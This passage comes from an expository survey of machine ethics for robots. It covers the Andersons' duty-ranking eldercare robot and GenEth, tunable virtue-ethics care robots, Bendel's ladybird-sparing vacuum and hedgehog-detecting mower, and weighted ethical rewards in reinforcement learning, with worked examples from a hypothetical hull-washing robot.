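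But even a separate checker depends on the controller for its options. In the NAO experiments, the controller supplied three points along the human's predicted path as possible destinations, and without them the layer would have had no rescue to select. Likewise, if the boatyard robot's planner knows only method A, the governor can stop the robot from polluting the harbour, but it cannot get the hull washed unless somebody has already taught the planner about barriers and partners.

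## An eldercare robot that chooses every action by weighing duties

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, designed an eldercare robot that uses an ethical principle to rank everything it could do next, then does whatever ranks highest. It has no separate component to check its choices. Recharging is ranked along with every other action. Michael Anderson told the Great Bend Tribune that "you are always in an ethical situation", because a robot that wastes its battery may not be ready to help someone later.

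The Andersons wanted ethics to give the robot reasons to act, not only to veto its actions as a governor does. Their paper *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* illustrates this with an imagined robot called ETHEL. It breaks off its rounds to fetch a nurse for a resident in distress. It lets another resident postpone his medicine, but tells a nurse when he ignores a second reminder, because a doctor has said he will soon be in pain without it.

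The Andersons' first program followed utilitarianism, which judges an action by the total good it produces. They then turned to the Scottish philosopher David Ross, who held that people have several duties at once, such as keeping promises and preventing harm. Each is a prima facie duty, which binds unless another duty outweighs it. Ross gave no rule for deciding which duty takes priority, and they set out to learn one from cases.

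### From perceptions to a ranking

The robot can take six actions: recharge, remind a patient to take a medicine, engage a patient who has not moved for a long time, warn a patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task. To choose one, it goes through these steps:

1. It reduces its sensor data and instructions to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "medication reminder time" and "refused medication".
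2. A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about those perceptions, scores each action on seven duties. A score of 2 means that the action satisfies the duty a lot, 1 somewhat and 0 not at all. Violations score −1 or −2.
3. The principle compares the actions in pairs by subtracting one set of scores from the other.
4. The robot sorts the actions by these comparisons and carries out the first.

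The principle is a list of clauses. Each clause sets a minimum difference *v* for every duty. Action *a*₁ is preferable to action *a*₂ if at least one clause *j* is satisfied in full:

score of *a*₁ on duty *i* − score of *a*₂ on duty *i* ≥ *v*ᵢⱼ, for every duty *i*

A negative minimum means that *a*₁ may do worse than *a*₂ on that duty, but only by so much.

### Reminding a patient or recharging

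Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, publish the scores for one choice, apparently at a moment when a reminder is due and the battery is not low. The robot reminds the patient. The full principle, which Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, reproduce, has ten clauses, and only one of them accounts for preferring the reminder to recharging:

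| Duty | Remind | Recharge | Difference | Minimum in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stay ready for work | −1 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the patient good | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Avoid leaving the patient without interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Prevent long immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

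Every difference reaches its minimum, so reminding ranks above the action it is compared with, and it also ranks above the other four. Both columns contain violations, as do the scores of the other four actions, so a robot that refused to violate any duty could not choose any of them. Sorting the actions avoids the standstill that Scheutz found in lists of prohibitions, because some action always ranks first.

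A low battery makes the choice harder. For a different situation in which the battery is low, Liao and colleagues give recharging 2 for readiness and reminding −2. If these scores replaced the ones in the table, the difference in readiness would be −4, which is below the minimum of −3, and no other clause would favour the reminder. No clause would favour recharging either, because all ten require an action to be at most 1 point behind on commitments, and recharging is 2 behind. The principle would leave the two actions unranked, and the robot might set off to remind the patient and run out of power on the way.

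A weighted sum like the one in Albus's RCS would nearly always select a single action here. The Andersons say they rejected fixed weights because they had proved in earlier work that such weights cannot capture how duties interact. Clauses can express a trade-off that holds only up to a point, but they can also leave some cases uncovered.

### Learning the principle from cases

The Andersons fill such gaps by adding cases. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that collects pairs of actions from an ethicist, along with the ethically relevant features of each action and a verdict on which is better. The program then searches for clauses that fit all the verdicts. The paper's main example is a car that can take control from its driver.

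In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist says the car should leave the driver in control. Subtracting the worse action's scores from the better action's on three duties (preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy) gives (0, 0, 2). GenEth also stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as a verdict the principle must not produce. GenEth starts with one clause whose minimums are as low as possible, (−2, −2, −2), so the clause accepts both verdicts. Raising the last minimum to −1 excludes the wrong verdict and keeps the right one.

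In the next case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist says the car should take over. The difference is (0, 2, −2), which fails the clause because of the −2 for autonomy. GenEth therefore tightens the first clause to (−2, −1, −1) and adds another, (−2, 1, −2), under which the car may override the driver if doing so keeps the car in its lane better.

The program begins with no list of duties. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it prompts the ethicist to say what distinguishes them. The ethicist may identify a new feature, which adds a new duty, or widen the range of scores for an existing feature. In the example, this process added duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people.

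After six cases the principle had five clauses, one of which requires only that an action be better at staying in lane. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car considers steering back. Steering back satisfies the lane clause, while leaving the driver alone satisfies another clause about preventing harm, so under the principle each action is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system needs, and they expect more cases to refine the principle. Adding the swerve as a case would fix this fault, but only if someone thinks to include it.

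Because each clause comes from particular cases, the Andersons expected their robots to justify an action by citing the clause and the cases behind it. By 2018 the eldercare robot could not yet do this, according to a paper the Andersons wrote with Liao and colleagues. The paper adds a form of logic that represents each comparison as an argument attacking another. After a patient refuses medicine, for example, the explanation for warning the patient instead of recharging is that preventing harm matters more in this situation than readiness or a small loss of autonomy. The paper left linking the clauses to their original cases for future work.

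### Tests on the NAO robot and with ethicists

The first physical version was a NAO robot with only three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. An overseer, typically a physician, enters when a medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do and how soon, and how much benefit it offers and when that benefit would be lost. Scientific American describes how the robot recalculates the duty scores as time passes. It can find the patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and email the overseer. It sends the email only once the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

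The Andersons and the roboticist Vincent Berenz later extended the NAO robot to weigh seven duties. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) covers both a simulated robot and a real one. These demonstrations show that a learned principle can control a robot, but not that its choices are good, which the Andersons examined on paper.

In a 2014 test called an Ethical Turing Test, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, about 88%. In every dilemma, a majority of the ethicists agreed with it.

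The figure is biased in the program's favor, because 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train it, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with all 28 of its answers. Without that person, the agreement is 95 of 112, or about 85%. The fairest evidence would come from the 11 or so questions that were not in the training cases. The test also covered four separate principles, but not the ten-clause one for eldercare.

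### Whose judgment the robot learns

Susan Anderson wants robots to learn from ethicists rather than ordinary people, whose record she calls "pretty bad". This puts the Andersons at odds with projects such as MIT's Moral Machine, which asks the public what a self-driving car should do when a fatal crash is unavoidable. They also hold that a machine should not make decisions where ethicists truly disagree.

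How often the robot would have to hand over a decision depends on what counts as agreement among the ethicists. All five sided with the program in 17 of the 28 dilemmas, and at least one dissented in the other 11. Anderson and Anderson treat a majority as a consensus. If they required unanimity, the robot would have to hand over about four decisions in ten. The ethicists disagreed with the program most over whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment, a task that Anderson and Anderson think is less suitable for a machine.

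Besides the verdicts, the robot learns a decision tree that turns perceptions into scores, using examples from the project's ethicist. Five people might agree that preventing harm outweighs a small loss of autonomy, but one person decided that a warning reduces autonomy by 1 point and notifying the overseer reduces it by 2. The test of agreement should cover these scores too, since a different score can reverse a ranking even if the principle stays the same.

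### Character settings for different care homes

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) let each workplace adjust its robot instead of seeking one answer that all ethicists accept. They cite studies in which people's expectations of the same robot vary with culture and setting. Virtue ethics judges character more than single acts, and holds that people learn to act well by watching good examples. Their robot's "character" has three settings: how much it favours the resident's autonomy, how much it favours the resident's wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts.

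Unlike the Andersons' robot, this one has a separate ethical layer, described as a governor. The robot starts with two rules: obey the resident, and report a resident who acknowledges a medicine reminder but doesn't take the medicine. It can break a rule if past cases support doing so and the result fits the robot's character. It consults the three cases most similar to its situation. The cases record the opinions of one care practitioner with more than ten years' experience.

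For example, recording a missed dose and moving on breaks the reporting rule but respects the resident's apparent choice. The layer scores wellbeing from −1 to 1. If a practitioner supported recording for the sake of autonomy, a robot with a wellbeing setting of 8 would still refuse to do it if the wellbeing score would fall below −0.2. At a setting of 2, it would accept a score as low as −0.8, provided the risk was also acceptable.

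Ramanayake and Nallur simulated four robots with different characters in six situations. The simulated resident kept postponing reminders, or acknowledging them without taking the medicine. When the medicine was one such as insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker after the first false acknowledgement. With a painkiller and no earlier missed doses, their responses differed. A bold robot that favoured autonomy eventually recorded the missed dose, a cautious one kept sending reminders, and one that favoured wellbeing alerted the care worker after two false acknowledgements.

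Two ethicists rated the behaviour from 1 to 5, and their ratings averaged about 4.1. Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, for a robot with moderate settings that kept nagging the resident about a painkiller. But Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to take each robot's character, rules and expert advice into account, so a high rating could mean that the robot acted consistently rather than well. One ethicist marked down two robots for following expert advice when their strong preference for autonomy should have led them to act against it.

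Local settings avoid forcing one culture's answer on everyone, but they don't determine whose preference applies when a care home and a resident disagree. A home may choose a high wellbeing setting for a resident who wants to be left alone. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that the settings are also crude, because each trait is one number that applies to every medicine. They say that their simplified simulation is not ready for real use.

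Some newer work on care robots, such as the rehabilitation robot of 2026, has returned to explicit rules. Other researchers are studying how people respond to the robots. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton report a pilot study in which 11 older adults and nine family care partners interacted with Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot trained for conversation and emotional support. Studies with real residents, unlike those with simulated ones, could show whether residents find a reminder considerate or intrusive.

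### When a perception is wrong

The Andersons' robot treats its perceptions as facts. Once it registers that a patient has refused medicine, warning the patient scores 1 for minimising harm and recharging scores −1, so the warning ranks first. If the robot misheard "I've taken it" as a refusal, it would threaten to report a patient who hadn't refused.

Liao and colleagues offer a partial remedy for conflicting perceptions. In their example, the robot registers that its battery is low, fully charged and abnormal. One rule treats "low" as a reason to reject "fully charged". The opposite rule applies only if the battery is normal, which "abnormal" rules out, so the robot concludes that the battery is low. Recharging then scores 2 for readiness instead of 1, although warning the patient still ranks highest. The method only helps when perceptions contradict each other, and a misheard refusal may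 not contradict anything else the robot perceives.

### Adding a duty to the environment

Nothing in GenEth restricts duties to people. Anderson and Anderson already treat the choice between waking and sleeping as ethical, partly because a waking machine uses more energy. To add a duty to keep a harbour clean, an ethicist would enter a case in which dirty water made the difference. In the boatyard, the scores might look like this (all of them invented):

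| Method | Clean harbour | Prompt work | Partner's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the ethicists agree that C is better than A. The difference is (3, 0, −1), and its reverse is (−3, 0, 1). GenEth could exclude the reverse by requiring that an action be no more than 2 points worse for the harbour. This clause alone rules out A, since both B and C beat it. But B and C each satisfy the clause when compared with the other, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. Someone must still decide whether half a litre of dirty water is worth a partner's trouble. If ethicists disagree about that, the Andersons hold that the robot should leave the choice to a person.

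Ethicists may not have the expertise to set the scores. A marine biologist is better placed to judge whether 5 litres deserves −1 or −2, and the answer may depend on the paint and the tide. Because the principle compares only the actions available now, a litre from the hundredth hull of the season would score the same as a litre from the first unless the designer gave the robot a perception for the total. With yes-or-no perceptions, the designer would also have to choose a threshold for dirty water.

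## A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds, and what robots can sense of the environment

Oliver Bendel, a professor at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland, chose a smaller moral problem than those in medicine or assisted driving. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that stops for beneficial insects, whereas an ordinary one sucks up beetles. Bendel calls it a simple moral machine, meaning one that follows a few rules in the standard situations it was built for. The design study dates from 2014, and his students built a prototype in 2017.

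### The decision tree

Bendel's decision tree, described in *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (Bendel, 2016), leads directly to an action, whereas the Andersons' only scores actions. The designer picks one task, lists the decisions the machine could reach, and finds yes-or-no questions that lead to them. Bendel calls the tree "annotated" because the designer attaches a written reason to each question where possible. Moral annotations are compulsory, and the designer can add others about cost or safe operation. Bendel thinks 10 to 20 questions are manageable.

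LADYBIRD's task is suction. Its tree asks roughly these questions:

1. **Is anything in the way?** If not, the robot keeps cleaning. The only assumption here is that cleaning an empty floor harms nobody.
2. **Is it an animal?** The moral assumption, which Bendel attributes to many people, is that one should not hurt or kill animals, especially harmless and useful ones. If the object is not alive, other factors apply. A robot that can classify objects could also save dropped jewellery, for example.
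3. **Is it small enough to be sucked in?** A ladybird is, but a cat is not, so the robot need not stop for the cat. This assumes that suction is the only danger.
4. **Is it a kind of animal to spare?** The robot stops for a ladybird. It can make an exception for spiders, isopods and flies, because some owners want them gone. Bendel admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach.

The third assumption is too narrow. The cat in Scheutz's example, which sprained its ankle jumping off a vacuum cleaner, was never at risk of being sucked in. Bendel himself wants the robot to avoid harassing cats and dogs, and to stop for a lizard that has escaped its terrarium and may be injured. Both behaviours would need extra branches.

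The tree also doesn't specify how much cleaning time a ladybird is worth. Stopping for one is a hard constraint, so the robot stops however long the delay. The advantage of a hard constraint is that an inspector can test it by putting a ladybird on the floor.

Besides having the robot stop, Bendel considers having it scare the animal away, inform the owner, or collect ladybirds in a separate container for the owner to release. Collecting the insects would let the robot keep cleaning but could injure them.

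### What the prototype could detect

Bendel planned three tests for recognising a ladybird. A colour sensor would look for red or yellow, pattern recognition would measure the spots and the distances between them, and image recognition would identify the whole animal. He wanted to combine them because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

How to combine the tests is partly a moral choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that each test recognises 90% of ladybirds but also accepts 10% of pizza crumbs, and that the errors are independent. If the robot stops only when all three tests are positive, it almost never stops for a crumb but misses 27% of the ladybirds. If it stops when at least one is positive, it misses only 0.1% of the ladybirds but stops for 27% of the crumbs. The designer has to decide which mistake is worse, and the tree's yes-or-no question about animals hides that decision.

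*Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (Bendel, 2019) reports that three business informatics students built the prototype from ready-made modules, adapted the tree and wrote the rules in Java. The small mobile robot recognised ladybirds "or similar objects" and stopped working while they were there. According to *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018), a release from one of Bendel's publishers, it identified ladybirds by their colouring and waited until the insect had moved on. A robot like this also needs a time limit, because it could otherwise mistake a pizza crumb for a ladybird and wait indefinitely.

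Robotic lawn mowers pose a more serious danger to animals, so between June 2019 and January 2020 Bendel's students built HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a mower with a thermal camera. When the camera detects something warm, the mower uses image recognition, which the students trained on hundreds of photos, to check for a hedgehog, and stops if it finds one.

Rasmussen and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 commercial robot mowers on dead hedgehogs, and none detected the bodies without touching them. A thermal camera might not have helped in that test, since a cold body does not stand out. But some of the mowers consistently did no damage when they hit a hedgehog. A manufacturer could therefore protect hedgehogs to some extent through the mower's construction, without any moral rule in its software.

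### Is it arbitrary to spare ladybirds?

People may object that a rule protecting one kind of insect makes an arbitrary choice of insect. At one of Bendel's talks, an audience member called ladybirds little monsters that overrun and destroy the world. Bendel replies that some species do threaten plants and other animals but most are useful or harmless, and that LADYBIRD is about the principle in any case.

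This is a fair reply for a demonstration, but it does not help a manufacturer who must choose which species to protect. The harlequin ladybird, for instance, is invasive in Europe and competes with native ladybirds, and a robot that relies on colour would often spare both.

More generally, Bendel argues against the claim that moral machines need a single ethics for the whole world. In many situations in the home and garden, he says, only the residents' morality counts, and the robot does what its owner would do. Manufacturers could sell different versions with labels, and buyers would choose as they do with fair-trade products.

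He also designed a "morality menu" for LADYBIRD. *The Birth of the Morality Menu* describes a display on which the owner switches rules on or off with sliders. *Development of a Morality Menu* says that owners transfer their own morality to the machine. Nobody had implemented the LADYBIRD menu when that was written, though students later built one with nine rules for a chatbot. Vanderelst and Winfield instead recommended ethics that users cannot adjust, because they worried about bad settings, although with ladybirds the worst setting only makes the robot work like an ordinary vacuum cleaner.

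Owners who choose which species a robot spares will tend to protect animals they like, although the animals have more at stake than the owners do. Bendel recognises this problem elsewhere, when he writes that ugly, rare or ecologically necessary animals also deserve protection. A house spider that eats flies might qualify. Hedgehogs are in decline, so what a mower does to them matters to more people than the owner of the lawn.

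Bendel's design for a car offers a stronger defence. The car always brakes for a person, avoids larger animals and gives rare species special consideration, but it ignores insects and molluscs. If it braked for every insect, it might stand still throughout the warmer months. A vacuum cleaner can spare an insect that a car would hit because stopping for insects delays the cleaning by only a few minutes but would make the car useless. Ladybirds are also slow and seldom fly off repeatedly, which makes them easier to spare than flies.

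The line between species then depends partly on how much of a burden it is to protect each one, which is less arbitrary than how much people like them. But the designer makes this comparison in advance, and the robot cannot revise it. A vacuum cleaner in a house with hundreds of hibernating ladybirds would have the same problem as the car.

### What a robot needs before it can protect air or water

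A ladybird is either in the robot's way or not, whereas air and water can be more or less clean. Before a robot can act on a concern for either, it needs four things:

- **A measurable quantity.** For water this could be turbidity, which is cloudiness, or dissolved oxygen, which fish need to breathe. For air it could be the mass of fine particles in each cubic metre.
- **A sensor.** A turbidity sensor shines light into the water and measures how much the particles scatter. It does not register dissolved copper from a ship's paint, so water can look clean to the sensor and still be toxic.
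- **A threshold or a weight.** The World Health Organization's 2021 guideline for fine particles is 15 micrograms per cubic metre averaged over 24 hours. One high reading doesn't exceed it, so the robot has to keep a record.
- **A model of what its own actions change.** Without one, the robot knows that the water is dirty but not whether another method would make it cleaner.

Robots already carry some of the sensors. Scheutz, Law and Scheutz (2021), in *EnviRobots*, mention a robot that collects litter from the surface of rivers and lakes while it measures acidity, turbidity and temperature. Its live stream lets ecologists track water quality, so people can still judge what the readings mean. To use the readings in its own choices, the robot would also need the threshold and the model.

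The boatyard shows how hard it is to put the sensor in the right place. Suppose the harbour basin is 50 metres long, 40 metres wide and 3 metres deep, so that it holds 6 million litres. Method A releases 5 litres of dirty water with a turbidity of 1,000 units. Once this has mixed evenly, the basin's turbidity has risen by about

1,000 × 5 / 6,000,000 ≈ 0.0008 units

If the sensor can only detect differences of 0.1 units or more, the robot could wash 120 hulls with method A before the reading changed. Until then, a robot that relied on this sensor would classify method A as harmless.

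The designer can move the sensor next to the hull, where the dirty water is still concentrated. The robot can then measure its discharge, but not the state of the harbour. Its concern for the harbour has become a concern for its own discharge, and somebody else has to work out how much the harbour can absorb. The limit of 2 litres per hull depends on such a calculation. If the yard washes 400 hulls a season and the harbour can absorb only 100 litres, the limit should be 0.25 litres per hull, which even method B exceeds.

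### Why a harbour is harder to protect than a person

Winfield's consequence engine could work with crude predictions of where people would walk because it corrected them every half second. A person in danger can also shout or step back, which gives the robot new information while it can still act on it.

Effects on water show up much later, because bacteria take days to use up oxygen as they break down organic dirt. The standard laboratory test for this takes five days, so if the robot washes four hulls a day, it will have washed 20 before it can measure the effect of the first. Frequent re-planning cannot make up for a bad model over that period. Arkin's method of comparing the forecast with the actual damage also works poorly, because the robot cannot tell which of the 20 hulls caused the drop in oxygen, or whether any of them did.

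The cause may well be elsewhere. Suppose a ferry stirs up mud near the quay. A robot whose threshold applies to the harbour's turbidity will stop work, although its washing made almost no difference. Applying the threshold to the robot's own discharge avoids this, but the robot will then keep washing even when the harbour is already at its limit. A designer could place a sensor on each side of the hull and subtract one reading from the other to remove the effect of what the current brings in. This helps with mud from the ferry but not with oxygen, because oxygen levels fall long after the water has left the quay.

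The problem is smaller indoors. A cleaning robot that stirs up fine dust can pause for a few minutes and check whether the reading falls. If the reading stays high, the source is more likely to be something else, such as cooking.

Feedback is even quicker for a solar panel that turns to follow the sun, because a controller can learn within seconds whether turning the panel increased its power. *How Green Is Your Robot?*, an article from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, describes a comparison by SolarPeer 360, a Nigerian project that combines solar tracking with energy sharing. Average power rose from 3.83 watts with a fixed panel to 6.14 watts with tracking.

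A robot can cause harm too far away for its sensors to detect. When the hull washer charges its battery, the emissions may come from a power station 100 kilometres away. The robot would need data from the electricity supplier, and could then wait to charge until wind or solar power was plentiful. But waiting may conflict with other values, since an eldercare robot that delayed charging might have no power left when a patient needed help.

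Some researchers penalise changes that the designer never listed, so they don't have to choose particular quantities. But a robot can only be penalised for changes that somebody can measure.

### Environmental work, small footprints and environmental choices

People use "sustainable robotics" to mean several things. A drone that maps illegal logging does environmental work. A drone made of recycled parts that uses little electricity has a small footprint, meaning that its manufacture, use and disposal do little damage. A drone that keeps its distance from nesting birds takes the environment into account in its choices. One drone could have all these qualities, but having one doesn't guarantee the others, so a recycled drone on a conservation mission might still frighten nesting birds.

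Bendel designed a photography drone with this problem in mind. It avoids flying birds and photographs skittish animals only from a suitable height. The hull-washing robot that assigns a weight to dirty water also makes environmental choices, though its job is commercial and it may be built from unrecyclable materials.

Scheutz and colleagues describe two robots that together collect and sort waste with over 80% accuracy, and a solar-powered amphibious robot that gathers litter and removes water hyacinth, an invasive plant. They also want robots to change people's behaviour. In a series of experiments, participants chose the energy setting on a washing machine, and a robot called iCat responded with facial expressions, coloured lights and phrases. Negative social feedback, such as a sad face, worked best. In 2021, Scheutz and colleagues found only eleven papers on social robots that encourage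 sustainable behaviour, from six research groups.

A robot has an environmental footprint as a product. In *On sustainable robotics* (Robohub, 2021), Winfield wrote that robots should be made from sustainable materials, use little energy, and be easy to repair and recycle. He was "ashamed to say" that very little robotics research dealt with these requirements. He welcomed Michael Fisher's proposal for a British standard, which would also cover the effects of using, maintaining and cleaning a robot, and of its failures in the field.

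Engineers have since built tools for some of this. The Robotics Eco-Label, a project at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, rates seven aspects of a robot, including its materials, processors and motors, on five measures such as carbon footprint and energy efficiency. A weighted matrix turns the ratings into one score from 0 to 100. The project's developers have not yet fixed the weights, a choice like the designer's choice of *w* for the hull washer. Here, though, engineers use the score to improve the design, and the robot itself never uses it. Another tool finds the lightest robot arm that can do a given job, so that buyers don't pay for capacity they don't need.

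A robot with a small environmental footprint can still do harm. Andra Keay, who runs the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, ranks sustainability in five levels in Robohub's *The 5 levels of Sustainable Robotics* (2023). The top level is for robots that power or repair themselves, and her examples include solar-powered crop sprayers. Winfield doubts that anyone would consider a robot designed to spray pesticides truly sustainable. Keay's top level is about how a robot is powered and repaired, while Winfield objects to what it does to the field. A sprayer that used less pesticide might satisfy both, but it would still need a mechanism to switch off its nozzle when bees were nearby.

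The robot's own choices seem to get the least attention. None of Keay's five levels deals with them. Of the four projects IEEE RAS describes, two help engineers assess footprints and two are environmental uses, SolarPeer 360 and a beach-cleaning robot that is also used to teach children. Billard (2025) names the same two concerns in her title, *Designing and using robots for environmental sustainability*. All of these sources leave out the robot's own choices, though a few lists and a title are weak evidence about a whole field.

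Research on animals comes closer to the robot's own choices, but dedicated work on AI and animals is also relatively rare, according to *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*. *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* (2026) reports that Bendel proposed a separate discipline for machines that operate around animals in August 2026, during a session on environmental robotics at a robot philosophy conference in Dublin. He argued that animal-friendly design can reduce the harm machines do in animal habitats and sometimes help animals survive. Animals are a sensible place to start, because a camera can detect a hedgehog before the mower reaches it, whereas the harbour's oxygen falls only days after the robot has finished cleaning the hull.

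## Reward functions that put clean surroundings first

LADYBIRD stops for an insect because its designers wrote a rule that makes it stop. A robot can also learn how to behave by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and the robot gradually finds the behaviour that earns the largest total. A designer can build in a value such as cleanliness by changing these numbers, for example by subtracting points for every litre of dirty water.

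The hard part is deciding how many points the robot should lose for polluting. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to pollute anyway. Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan Antonio Rodriguez-Aguilar, AI researchers in Barcelona, developed a way to calculate a penalty that is large enough. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) calculate it for a single value, civility, in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*.

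### Individual and ethical rewards

Their agent receives two rewards. The individual reward, *R*₀, measures how well it does its task, and the ethical reward, *R*ᵥ, measures how well it upholds the value. Part of *R*ᵥ comes from norms, which prohibit, permit or oblige actions. The agent loses 1 point whenever it breaks a norm. The rest comes from rating actions on a scale from −1 to 1, because some actions are good without being obligatory. When the agent performs a praiseworthy action, it earns that action's rating. A blameworthy but permitted action scores 0, so that the ratings do not restrict the agent more than the norms do.

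A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as possible. They call the ethical policy that does the task best "ethical-optimal".

Ordinary learning algorithms need a single reward, so the designer combines the two as *R*₀ + *w*ₑ*R*ᵥ. The "ethical embedding" is the search for the smallest weight *w*ₑ at which every policy with the highest combined reward is also ethical-optimal. It has three steps:

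1. Compute the convex hull, which is the set of policies that come out best for at least one weight.
2. Find the policy on the hull with the highest ethical value and the runner-up, which they call the "second-best value vector".
3. Calculate the weight at which the ethical policy overtakes the runner-up.

If *V*₀ and *V*ᵥ are the totals that a policy can expect of each reward, with a star for the ethical policy and a prime for the runner-up, the condition is

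*w*ₑ > (*V*₀′ − *V*₀\*) / (*V*ᵥ\* − *V*ᵥ′)

The weight must exceed the individual reward that the agent gives up by behaving ethically, divided by the ethical reward that it gains.

### The Public Civility Game

The method's main example is a small grid world in which two agents travel to their destinations. The agent on the left learns, while the one on the right follows a fixed behaviour with a little randomness. When the learner finds garbage in its way, it can throw the garbage aside, which hurts the other agent if it hits them, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The learner gets 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 point for each step on the way. It also loses 1 ethical point for hitting the other agent and gains 1 for using the bin.

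Three policies are on the convex hull:

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil: throws the garbage regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Civil: takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The individual values are far below 20 because a reward loses 30% of its worth with each step of delay. They correspond to the civil agent taking two more steps than the uncivil one.

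With the weight set to 7.1, an agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to take the garbage to the bin. Its rewards settled at the civil policy's values in fewer than 1,500 episodes. But at that weight the civil policy scores only slightly higher than the regimented one, about 2.29 compared with 2.28, so an agent that learned slightly less well could easily end up with the regimented policy. A designer who isn't worried about staying close to the original rewards should probably choose a much larger weight.

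The choice of weight depends more on the runner-up than on the worst policy. A designer who compared only the civil and uncivil policies would calculate that any weight above about 5.5 was enough, but with a weight of 6 the agent would learn the regimented policy.

### The closest competitor in the boatyard

A designer could make the same mistake in the boatyard. Suppose the hull washer's score for a job is −(minutes) − *w* × (litres), and the designer wants it to learn the cleanest method, B. B beats A once *w* exceeds 3.33, so a designer who considers only those two might set *w* to 4. The scores are then −40 for A, −37 for B and −29 for C, so the robot learns C. As in the earlier comparison of costs, C beats A when *w* is above 1.25, and B beats C only when *w* is above 20. The required weight therefore depends on B's closest competitor, C.

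The required weight rises if C improves. If the yard buys a tighter barrier and C lets in only 0.6 litres, B saves just 0.1 litres for its 10 extra minutes. *w* then has to exceed 100, which means the robot values a litre at more than 100 minutes of work. Most harbours would sensibly choose C, but the embedding is designed to find the weight that makes the ethically best policy win, however long that policy takes. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of ethical behaviour may seem too restrictive, but defend it as necessary for a guarantee.

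Some reasonable methods never score best, whatever the weight. Suppose method D takes 30 minutes and lets in 0.9 litres. It is cleaner than the original C and faster than B, so a yard might well want it. But at every weight either B or C scores better, so the robot never learns D.

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) avoid this problem in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by leaving the choice to people. They compute all the Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. An organisation picks the policy it prefers from this list. The paper's example is a fire department that wants protocols to reflect values such as professionalism and teamwork. In the boatyard, all four methods would be on the list, including D, and the manager and the harbour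 authority could discuss them.

### What the guarantee assumes

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a suitable weight exists in any finite environment where at least one ethical policy exists. With that weight, the agent learns to behave ethically if its algorithm finds the best policy. They assume that the norms never contradict each other, which excludes moral dilemmas.

The assumption that ethical behaviour is possible fits litter better than dirty water. An agent can put all the litter in a bin and still reach its destination, but every way of washing the hull pollutes the harbour a little. If the robot can stand still, the policy with the highest ethical value is to leave the hull unwashed, because then no dirty water enters the harbour.

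Suppose the yard gives the robot 60 points for a finished hull. B then earns 25 − 0.5*w* and standing still earns 0, so the robot stops working once *w* exceeds 50. It learns B only when *w* is between 20 and 50. With the tighter barrier, it would never learn B, because it would stop working before *w* reached 100. To get the hull washed, the designer has to make washing an obligation or accept some pollution.

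The guarantee also covers only what the agent does after it has learned. While learning, the agent can still hit others with garbage and discover the penalty. A hull washer that learned this way in a real harbour would pollute it many times before improving, so the designer has to train it in a simulator. The guarantee then depends on whether the simulator predicts the litres correctly and whether the robot can sense what actually reaches the water.

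People still supply the ethical rewards. According to *ME*, a paper on modelling ethical values for reinforcement learning, programmers commonly set such numbers by hand and tune them. The embedding calculates the weight, but it can't detect when someone has rated the wrong action as praiseworthy. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) adds that moral preferences are harder to describe precisely than other goals, and that people judge the same behaviour differently. One response is to learn the values and their weights from groups of people, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to do.

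### Rewarding an outcome instead of an action

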